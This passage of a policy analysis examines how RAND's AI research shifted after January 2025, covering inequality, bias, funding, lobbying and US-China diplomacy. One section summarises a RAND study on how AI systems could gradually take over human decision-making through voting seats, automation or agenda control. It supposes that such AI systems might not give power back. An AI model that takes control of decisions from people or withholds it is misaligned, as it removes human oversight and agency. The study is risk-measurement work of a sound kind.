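The gap matters because Romanosky and colleagues suggested that progress may depend on the states and on voluntary action by companies and nonprofits. If Congress overrides state law without setting strong rules of its own, voluntary measures will be most of what remains. RAND has so far said little about whether they would be enough on their own.

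### Where the research on inequality went

Welburn, who had worried about concentrated wealth, kept working on AI's social effects, a concern that doesn't depend on a foreign adversary. He was the first author of *The Future of Artificial Intelligence Policy Is the Future of Competing Demands* (2025), part of a project to rethink social and economic policy. RAND said the volume found great potential benefits from AI and an urgent need to manage the risks, including risks to privacy, individual rights and democratic processes. It also raised the question of what productivity gains would mean for human flourishing and the social contract.

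Sytsma (2025), in *Managing AI's Economic Future*, asked how governments could encourage growth without letting inequality grow too much. He distinguished horizontal automation, in which machines take over work that people did (a warehouse replaces its packers with robots), from vertical automation, in which better machines do work that is already automated (the warehouse buys better robots). Sytsma tested 81 combinations of incentives and disincentives in thousands of simulated futures, looking for policies that would work well in many of them rather than ideally in one. Every top-performing combination strongly encouraged vertical automation. For a government that wants to keep growth at its historical rate and also manage inequality, he suggested moderately constraining horizontal automation.

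Sytsma cites competition with China as a reason AI might spread through the economy before governments have a policy for it. The harm he describes is still inequality caused by domestic automation. His report came out in May 2025, so he had probably done much of the work before the inauguration.

RAND's *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor* (2025) treated job losses as a budget problem, which matters even to treasury officials who aren't interested in inequality. About 84 per cent of federal revenue comes from labour, so the government could lose much of its tax base if AI replaced workers who then found no other jobs. If competition pushed the price of AI down to its cost, falling prices could also make the federal debt harder to repay.

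RAND's social policy researchers also used backcasting in a workshop on AI governance, where participants pictured a future they wanted and then described how to get there (proceedings in RAND, 2025). RAND's crisis games, by contrast, start with a disaster already under way.

A rough count of where this research came from covers the RAND publications on governance, liability, fairness and economic harm mentioned above, plus one paper on equity discussed below. The project's first volume counts as seven reports, the number given in RAND's *Rethinking Social and Economic Policy Systems*. The count excludes testimony and the revenue paper, which may already be one of the seven.

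| Part of RAND | To the end of 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Global and Emerging Risks | 2 | 1 |
| Social and economic policy | 0 | 9 |
| Not identified | 1 | 1 |

A difference of one title is too small to establish a decline in the frontier AI division. The counts do not come from a complete catalogue and they exclude RAND Europe, so some work may have moved there unnoticed. Seven of the nine social policy titles belong to one project. But the counts do show that RAND as a whole continued to research economic harm after Trump took office, mostly outside the centres that study frontier AI.

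### Bias, the likeliest subject to have faded

Welburn told the 2024 panel that the lack of diversity among people who build AI leads to racial and gender bias in their models. He wanted RAND to make diversity a strong part of its AI research agenda. Before the change of administration, TASP itself had published a paper on equity in AI standards by Pokhriyal, Najera and colleagues.

None of the later work described so far from RAND's frontier AI centres has bias as its main subject. Given how openly the administration opposed equity programmes, interest in bias may well have faded at these centres, but the evidence is too weak to prove it. One paper and a few remarks on a panel do not amount to a research programme, and RAND may have published on bias elsewhere. Its social policy researchers still write about avoiding inequity, so there was no general ban on the word.

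### Boudreaux's slow catastrophe

Boudreaux was still studying gradual harm in 2026, now with the mathematician Alvin Moon. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?*, they explained how people could lose their agency, the capacity to set and pursue their own goals, without any dramatic moment. They based their model on social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. The theory includes the idea of a decisive coalition, a set of members who can together settle the outcome.

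Suppose a committee of five people approves loans by majority vote, so any three members can decide. If AI systems take two seats, every majority still includes at least one person. If they take a third, they can always outvote the people. Boudreaux calls this AI enfranchisement. People could also lose their say if the bank automates the decision and stops asking the committee, which he calls disenfranchisement.

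He considers the third mechanism, agenda control, the most subtle. People still hold all five seats and vote freely, but an AI chooses which ten of a thousand applications they see, and they never learn about the other 990.

Each step towards automation may be reasonable on its own, so Boudreaux wants to measure trends, such as how often people overrule an AI's recommendation and how much time they have to decide. He and his colleagues are developing "agency audits" that would assess a new model's effect on human decision-making, just as existing tests assess how useful it would be in a cyberattack. He thinks the loss of human agency could become permanent because the AI systems might not give power back, people might have lost the skills they need, and removing AI from so many institutions would be expensive.

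This is recognisably the danger he described in 2024, and it still does not depend on a foreign enemy, but the remedy is less forceful. In 2024 he wanted outsiders to check technology companies' claims and suggested more money for the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against deceptive businesses. Agency audits would produce a measurement that governments, companies or researchers could use, but he did not say who would make a company act on a bad result. The interview also treated the theme more narrowly, as he said nothing about bias or inequality.

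### Anger over jobs as a foreign weapon

RAND's Societal Warfare games made social harm part of a national security crisis. Arnold, Doll and colleagues (2026) described seven games that RAND ran in its usual format between June 2025 and April 2026. In the scenario, China runs an information campaign that exploits Americans' grievances about AI safety and about losing their jobs to AI, then physically attacks AI infrastructure. Players act as senior security officials and have to respond while protest, foreign influence, hacking and sabotage become hard to tell apart.

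Matheny had already named foreign disinformation to the Senate as a threat from AI in March 2023, but RAND's treatment of job losses changed. Welburn had treated concentrated wealth as harmful in itself and traced it to ownership of the technology. In the games, the danger is unrest and violence, the attack comes from China, and the readers are people responsible for national security. By the four-part test this is a reframing, though the remedies changed less than the description of the problem.

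One of the six recommendations is to treat public trust as a national security priority and to build it through workforce retraining, stronger communities, education about AI and credible safety commitments from AI companies. All of these proposals could have appeared in an ordinary social policy report that didn't mention China. Better coordination between federal and state officials would also be useful in any wave of unemployment. Another recommendation is to give the government more visibility into frontier AI development, which was the purpose of the reporting duties Matheny and Alstott had proposed in 2023. The rest of the list, including faster attribution of attacks, options for retaliation and joint responses with allies, makes sense only if there is an adversary.

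The players thought hostile messages worked because the audience already distrusted the government and AI companies, not because the messages were convincing. This supports the social measures, because if they were right, blocking foreign accounts would leave the distrust in place. Distrust can also arise without mass unemployment. RAND experts quoted in its newsletter, *Policy Currents*, said AI appeared so far to be creating jobs. But the games can't show how the public would react, because their designers wrote both the grievances and the Chinese campaign.

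Justifying help for workers as a way to prevent unrest could distort who gets it. If two towns each lost 1,000 jobs to AI but only one rioted after seeing Chinese propaganda, a programme meant to prevent unrest would send its money there, although the other town needed it just as much. Officials could also judge the programme a success once the riots stopped, whether or not anyone had found work. If China stopped using job losses in its propaganda, the case for retraining would be much weaker.

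Legitimate protest is also at risk. Many Americans have good reasons to be angry about losing a job or to distrust an AI company's safety claims, and RAND's researchers share some of their safety concerns. An official who has learned to see those complaints as an opening for China may investigate the protesters first and treat the company that cut the jobs or broke its promises as a secondary issue.

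Still, the security framing can reach people whom a report on inequality would not. Members of the National Security Council do not normally deal with worker retraining, and an administration hostile to regulation might ignore a labour economist's request that AI companies make credible safety commitments. It may consider the same request if it is presented as a defence against China. The framing will only help, though, if officials act on the social recommendations as well as those on attribution and retaliation, which fit their existing jobs much better.

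Other RAND researchers treated social harm as a strategic concern even when no attack was involved. Jackson already subtracts social disruption when defining success in AI. In a June 2026 podcast, RAND (2026) presented Michael Mazarr's view that the countries best able to handle AI's social shocks may be the ones that thrive. On this reasoning, a small town's lost income and skills matter because they weaken the country, even if China takes no notice of the town. But because those losses matter for their effect on national strength, a government could still decide that some people's losses were too small to count.

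## Funding, organisation and other explanations for the changes

By 2026 some RAND researchers were presenting even job losses as a weakness that China could exploit. RAND earns most of its money from federal agencies, so it is natural to suspect that it adapted its AI research to suit a new administration. The suspicion rests on three claims:

- RAND's research on frontier AI changed after January 2025.
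- It changed in the direction the administration wanted.
- No other cause explains the change as well.

Publication dates and texts provide much of the evidence needed to test the first two claims. The last is harder to test because RAND's organisation, its income and AI itself were changing at the same time.

### What changed, and in whose direction

Much of what looks new in 2025 had started earlier. Mitre and Predd launched RAND's AGI programme eleven months before the election, and the FEMA assessment and the five security levels for model weights also came before it. The Trump administration can't have prompted this work, although the subjects suited it.

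In one large change after January 2025, RAND's researchers mostly stopped recommending binding requirements for American AI developers and put more work into voluntary measures, resilience and emergency plans. The new administration wanted fewer rules, so it had good reason to prefer this advice.

Other work went against official policy. RAND criticised Trump's August 2025 deal on chip sales within days. Twelve days after the Action Plan, it called for deliberate diplomacy with China on shared dangers. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), RAND's Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon treated the race as a trap, concluding that both countries would keep speeding up until they could share information and check each other's promises. Their report came out in December 2025, late enough that a formal study could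 reflect the new politics. In April 2026 Frelinger and Mueller said explicitly that they were not offering a strategy for winning.

RAND's advice and federal policy can also come to match because the government changes its position. Trump's DNA screening rule came closer to Alstott's 2023 proposal than Biden's order had. RAND urged talks with China in August 2025, and the US and Chinese governments agreed to a formal AI dialogue thirteen months later. Someone who compared RAND with the White House only at the end of 2026 would find agreement on both subjects and might wrongly conclude that RAND had followed the administration.

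The retreat from binding duties on American developers is therefore the change that most needs explaining.

### New centres and new directors

RAND merged TASP and the Meselson Center into CAST on 1 October 2025. RAND said in its newsletter that the merger would combine policy analysis with technical expertise to help decision-makers deal with emerging threats. It described TASP as studying how AI and biotechnology change "the global competition and threat environment", and the Meselson Center as working to reduce biological and technological risks. That description of TASP dates from nine months into Trump's term, so it is weak evidence of how TASP's staff saw its work in 2023. But Alstott was already treating AI and synthetic biology as one problem that year, so RAND seems to have reorganised late to match how its researchers already worked.

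RAND lists eight research areas for CAST, none of them about fairness or employment. Five continue work on AI security, AI and biology, compute, energy, and resilience to biological disasters. A sixth is mirror life, a possible form of life built from mirror-image molecules that might endanger people, animals and plants. In a seventh, CAST is developing AI analysts to speed up its own research. The eighth is technology policy and governance, which includes developing and criticising specific legal options, so the centre has not formally given up regulation as a subject.

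The AGI programme was still an initiative inside TASP in September 2025, according to the volume by Kreps and colleagues. By March 2026 it had become a separate centre, the Center for the Geopolitics of AGI, alongside CAST. Joel Predd now directs it, and RAND lists its areas of work as framing the debate, strategy, planning and crisis games. Geopolitical research thus had its own centre, while the more technical work on AI and biology shared one.

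RAND also promoted the programme's other founder, Jim Mitre, to chief research officer from 12 January 2026, responsible for setting priorities for all its US-based research (RAND, 2026). Two months later, Matan Chorev replaced him as head of RAND Global and Emerging Risks (RAND, *Matan Chorev Appointed Vice President and Director*, 2026). Chorev had joined RAND only in March 2025, from the State Department's policy planning staff.

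Mitre had led the first Trump administration's National Defense Strategy, while Chorev had worked on Biden's transition and written the foreign policy part of the 2020 Democratic platform, according to The Trebuchet's *Matan Chorev* (2024). An institute that wanted a director who would please Trump's White House would be unlikely to have picked Chorev. Both men had made careers in security planning, which may help explain why work on strategy and preparedness kept growing. Neither appointment explains why RAND's researchers became more reluctant to recommend binding duties in 2025, although Mitre was already running the division by then.

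### Gifts for AI research

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has been a major donor to RAND's AI programme. It gave the first of six gifts for AI and emerging technology in April 2023, and its *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* describes a larger one from that October. The latest gift with a known date appears in *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)*, published by Good Ventures, a foundation that works with Open Philanthropy.

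| Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | $5.5 million | Start a technology policy training programme and a research fund |
| October 2023 | $10.5 million | Training, research fund, RAND's graduate school and a new China research centre |
| 2024 | $5 million | Emerging technology initiatives |
| 2024 | $2.5 million | Training and research fund (Open Philanthropy) |
| After July 2024 | $6 million | TASP (Open Philanthropy) |
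| May 2025 | $2.5 million | The same four purposes as in October 2023 |

The six gifts for AI and emerging technology total $32 million, and all came from Open Philanthropy's programme on risks from advanced AI. Open Philanthropy recommended a further $14 million for biosecurity research and training. In every case it let Matheny decide how to spend the money, so the purposes in the table are formally his choices.

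One purpose of the October 2023 grant for AI risk was, surprisingly, to fund a centre for research on China. RAND was using this donor's money to study China fifteen months before Trump returned to office.

RAND also names Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and the charities Longview and Founders Pledge among the donors to Global and Emerging Risks. CAST's researchers start much of their work themselves, with donors' support, and RAND pays for the AGI centre from gifts and its own operating income, so an official who disliked a study from either centre would often have no contract to cancel.

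### Contracts for everything else

The rest of RAND relies heavily on federal funding. According to RAND's *Consolidated Financial Statements*, federal agencies supplied 92 per cent of its US contract and grant revenue in the year to September 2025, up from 89 per cent the year before. Legis1, a site that follows lobbying and Congress, puts federal revenue in the year to September 2024 at $328 million, about ten times the total of the six AI gifts. RAND's listed clients for 2025 include DARPA and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, both of which have a direct interest in AI.

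RAND's contracts and grants brought in $426 million in each of the two years. Over the same period, its expenses rose by $80 million and donor contributions almost tripled, from $33 million to $97 million. Part of the increase in contributions may be money RAND had not yet received, since it counts an unconditional promise as income when the donor makes it.

Three weeks after forming CAST, RAND laid off 192 people worldwide, 73 of them at its Santa Monica headquarters (Casuso, 2025, *RAND Lays Off Local Workers*). Briefly's *California-based RAND Corp. cuts 11% of its workforce* put the cut at more than 11 per cent of all staff. A spokesman said RAND was returning to the staffing levels of a few years earlier, but did not say why. Those laid off in Santa Monica included policy analysts, social scientists and engineers, but their job titles do not show whether AI research lost more staff than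 other subjects.

*The Unraveling of Public Science*, by the Partnership for Public Service, found that federal agencies committed 23 per cent less to research and development contracts in fiscal 2025 than in the year before. RAND's revenue held steady, but agencies pay out committed money over months or years, so a fall in commitments can reduce a contractor's revenue later.

Donor funding therefore protects the AI researchers less than it seems to. If a CAST report on mandatory safety tests angered a senior official, the official couldn't withdraw a donor's gift but could decline to renew an unrelated defence study worth more than CAST's whole project. Matheny is responsible for both CAST's work and the defence research. Cruz made a similar connection in 2024, when he also demanded details of RAND's federal contracts in a letter about AI policy.

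### Was RAND protecting its contracts?

As an institution, RAND tried to win over the new government. According to Legis1, it hired the lobbying firm Mercury Public Affairs, whose team at first included Bryan Lanza, a former senior adviser to Trump's 2024 campaign. RAND paid the firm several hundred thousand dollars before ending the arrangement in May 2026, though Legis1's dates and totals for the contract are inconsistent. RAND also published a document on how much money its research had saved the government. In its review of 2025, RAND began with building a stronger military and promised savings for taxpayers.

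These efforts show that RAND's managers worried about federal money, but not that anyone altered AI research. Mercury lobbied on homeland security research, and Legis1 found no mention of particular bills in the filings. The review of 2025 still said that AGI might stop following human instructions, and quoted Predd's view that humanity is "utterly unprepared".

RAND researchers criticised the president's deal on chip sales almost at once, which one would not expect if managers had been softening the AI work. Documents could settle the matter, such as a draft that recommends mandatory testing when the published version doesn't, or an email telling someone to drop a project. No such document has become public, and RAND does not seem to have said that it changed its agenda for political reasons.

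A RAND response to the government's 2025 consultation on the Action Plan would be almost as useful. It would be a short text, written to the new administration within weeks of the inauguration, and could be compared line by line with Matheny's 2023 testimony. NITRD, the federal office that coordinates computing research, posted 10,068 responses, but it is unclear whether RAND sent one. If it did not, that would prove little, although RAND did answer a similar request from the Department of Energy that year.

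Researchers may also censor themselves, which would leave no emails as evidence. RAND's advice is at least compatible with this. RAND criticised Trump on chip exports, where it had Republican allies such as Tom Cotton, but became quiet about binding rules for American developers, over which Cruz had attacked it. This pattern is the strongest evidence for accommodation, but it would also appear if researchers had simply concluded that Congress would not pass such rules.

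### Causes older than the election

RAND's leaders were treating AI as a security problem well before 2025, as Matheny's and Alstott's testimony shows. This outlook explains the language of rivalry better than Trump's return to office does, because the same arguments appeared before the election.

But a security outlook can't explain the retreat from binding duties. Matheny and Alstott had the same outlook in 2023, and they wanted oversight of developers because they saw AI as a threat to the nation. Something else must have caused the change in recommendations.

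Donors are also a poor explanation for the retreat. If they had caused it, the terms of their gifts should have changed before the research did. The May 2025 gift was half the size of the comparable 2024 gift, but it was still for AI risk and had the same stated purposes as the October 2023 gift.

Donors explain much better why RAND kept studying loss of control when it received little attention in federal policy. RAND says that donors to the AGI centre have no influence over its findings or recommendations. That may well be true, but a donor can affect which subjects are studied without influencing the findings. If someone pays for ten studies of AI catastrophe and nobody pays for studies of biased hiring software, the institute will publish more about catastrophe, however honest its researchers are. The stated purposes of the six gifts do not include fairness or employment.

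### What better models explain

Some of RAND's research changed because AI systems improved a great deal between 2023 and 2026. Nevo told RAND that by July 2026 models could work with cloud laboratories, which run experiments ordered online, to design and make potentially concerning products with no human involved. He said CAST's evaluations, which it runs with METR in a joint project called Canary, showed models getting closer to synthesising pathogens on their own. Nevo gave no scores, so the size of the improvement is hard to judge from his account.

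If advances in AI caused the changes, new research should appear soon after models gain new abilities, and in the fields where they improved most. RAND's tests of AI agents and its growing concern about cyberattacks fit this explanation well. So does its interest in emergency planning, since rehearsing the response to an accident seems more worthwhile once models can act by themselves.

However, AI progress should also have strengthened the case for oversight. A developer whose model can order experiments from a laboratory needs more oversight than one whose model only writes text. The spread of open-weight models only partly answers this objection, because outside assessors could still have evaluated new releases.

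### Advice that someone might take

Researchers at a policy institute want officials to act on their work. In May 2025 Mitre told RAND that technologists lacked expertise in national security, while many security experts didn't know how the technology might develop. He and Predd wrote their paper on the five problems to give both groups a common starting point. Nevo similarly said that CAST understood the technology and had credibility with the national security community. To keep that credibility, CAST has to write about things that security officials can use.

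By this explanation, RAND's researchers still thought binding duties might be a good idea but saw no point in recommending them to a government that had just abolished some. Romanosky and colleagues reasoned similarly when they suggested looking for measures that don't need federal action. If RAND's researchers generally thought this way, one would expect stronger recommendations in their work for other readers. The one good example is the advice on mandatory incident reports that Somani and colleagues gave to governments in general. Clearly nobody at RAND had forbidden such ideas, and at least some of its researchers still believed in them. But this is only one study, and its readers could include American officials.

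Researchers trying to persuade an unsympathetic government can write the same text as researchers trying not to offend it. Telling these motives apart requires comparing the political risk of a recommendation with its chance of success. RAND published its criticism of the chip deal even though this risked annoying the White House. Congress was interested in tighter controls, so the advice might have had some effect. This suggests that RAND's researchers cared more about being useful than about avoiding offence. Binding duties were risky to recommend and unlikely to pass, so RAND's near-silence about them fits either motive.

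The change of administration probably altered what RAND's researchers thought worth recommending to Washington much more than what they studied or feared. Only the researchers and their managers know whether some were also nervous about the consequences for RAND.

### What other institutes wrote

The think tank CNAS used language very similar to RAND's, which suggests that RAND's own contracts or directors did not cause the change. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 CNAS report by Egan, Michaels and Withers, called risk management a prerequisite for progress and a way to make American leadership last. Its recommendations, much like RAND's, included joint exercises and plans for responding to incidents.

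They also warned that an AI disaster could set the industry back, as Three Mile Island and Chernobyl had set back nuclear power. Matheny had made the same argument under Biden, but it was even more useful under Trump, who cared mostly about competing.

The CNAS report went further than most of RAND's work for American readers in one respect. It advised the White House science office to prepare a plan for requiring companies to share information and test for dangerous capabilities, in case voluntary arrangements failed. A Washington institute could therefore still recommend binding requirements in late 2025, at least as a fallback. RAND's researchers could have done the same, so their reluctance looks like a choice.

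The Institute for Progress, which had published Nevo's essay on security, linked AI risk and rivalry with China even more closely. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues proposed extending America's lead over China, partly to allow more time to manage the risks and to gain leverage in negotiations. They also wanted faster work on verification and more resilience, and were wary of any new regulator that someone might misuse. RAND's Mitre had been warier of an all-out American effort to develop AI as fast as possible.

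These papers show that RAND's position was common, but both date from after January 2025, so they can't show that the other institutes had changed their positions. The three organisations may also hold similar positions because of who funds them. Founders Pledge, one of the donors to RAND's division, also paid for the CNAS report. Institutes outside the United States would make a better comparison. They saw the same improvements in AI but had less need to persuade Trump's officials, so if they too stopped recommending binding duties, the cause was probably not American politics.

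### The political turn of September 2026

In the autumn of 2026 the administration began to pay more attention to dangers that RAND had been studying. On 20 September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced an AI dialogue with China and a proposed system for the two countries to warn each other about incidents that threaten national security, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. But the two countries were still rivals, and on 8 September American agencies had accused six Chinese companies of copying the output of American models.

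Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted in *Before the first AI crisis* that Trump and Xi ended their two-day summit in Washington that week without a formal AI agreement. But the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue and set up the warning channel. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents*, they were still developing the channel on 12 November and also planned to exchange good practice on testing advanced models.

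On 29 September, Trump and six American technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap* describes a one-page document that calls for each company to have internal controls, a safety team, independent audits or evaluations, and a board committee to make sure problems get fixed. The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in their correspondence.

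The accord is voluntary. A former official who used to negotiate binding security agreements with companies analysed its wording in Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. The companies "believe" that each of them "should" adopt the controls, which is not an enforceable commitment. They used "will" only to promise regular meetings on standards and best practices. The accord is still closer to Alstott's idea of outside assessment than anything in the Action Plan, although it gives the auditors no power to hold back a model.

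RAND does not seem to have published a direct response to the accord or the dialogue. The closest thing is *AGI Rideout* (2026), a podcast released on 24 September, the week of the summit. Mueller warned in it against treating AI as a race that one state must win, and Frelinger called time an asset that a good strategy can gain, but they were explaining their paper from April. A quick response was possible, since the Institute for Security and Technology, where Kelly and his co-authors work, commented on the summit as it ended. A formal RAND report responding to the accord or the dialogue would probably not appear before 2027.

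The warning channel could also help test why RAND's researchers moved away from binding duties. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo pointed out that neither government can warn the other about incidents it hasn't heard of. Both would first need domestic systems that require large AI companies to report serious incidents. Trump abolished a different set of reporting duties in January 2025, but his diplomacy with China now provides a security argument for new ones.

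If RAND's researchers stopped recommending duties because no one in Washington would listen, they now have a reason to try again. They should then start recommending mandatory incident reporting again, first in their testimony and commentaries. If they still don't recommend it while the government builds a channel that depends on such reports, it will look more likely that they have changed their minds or are protecting RAND's contracts.
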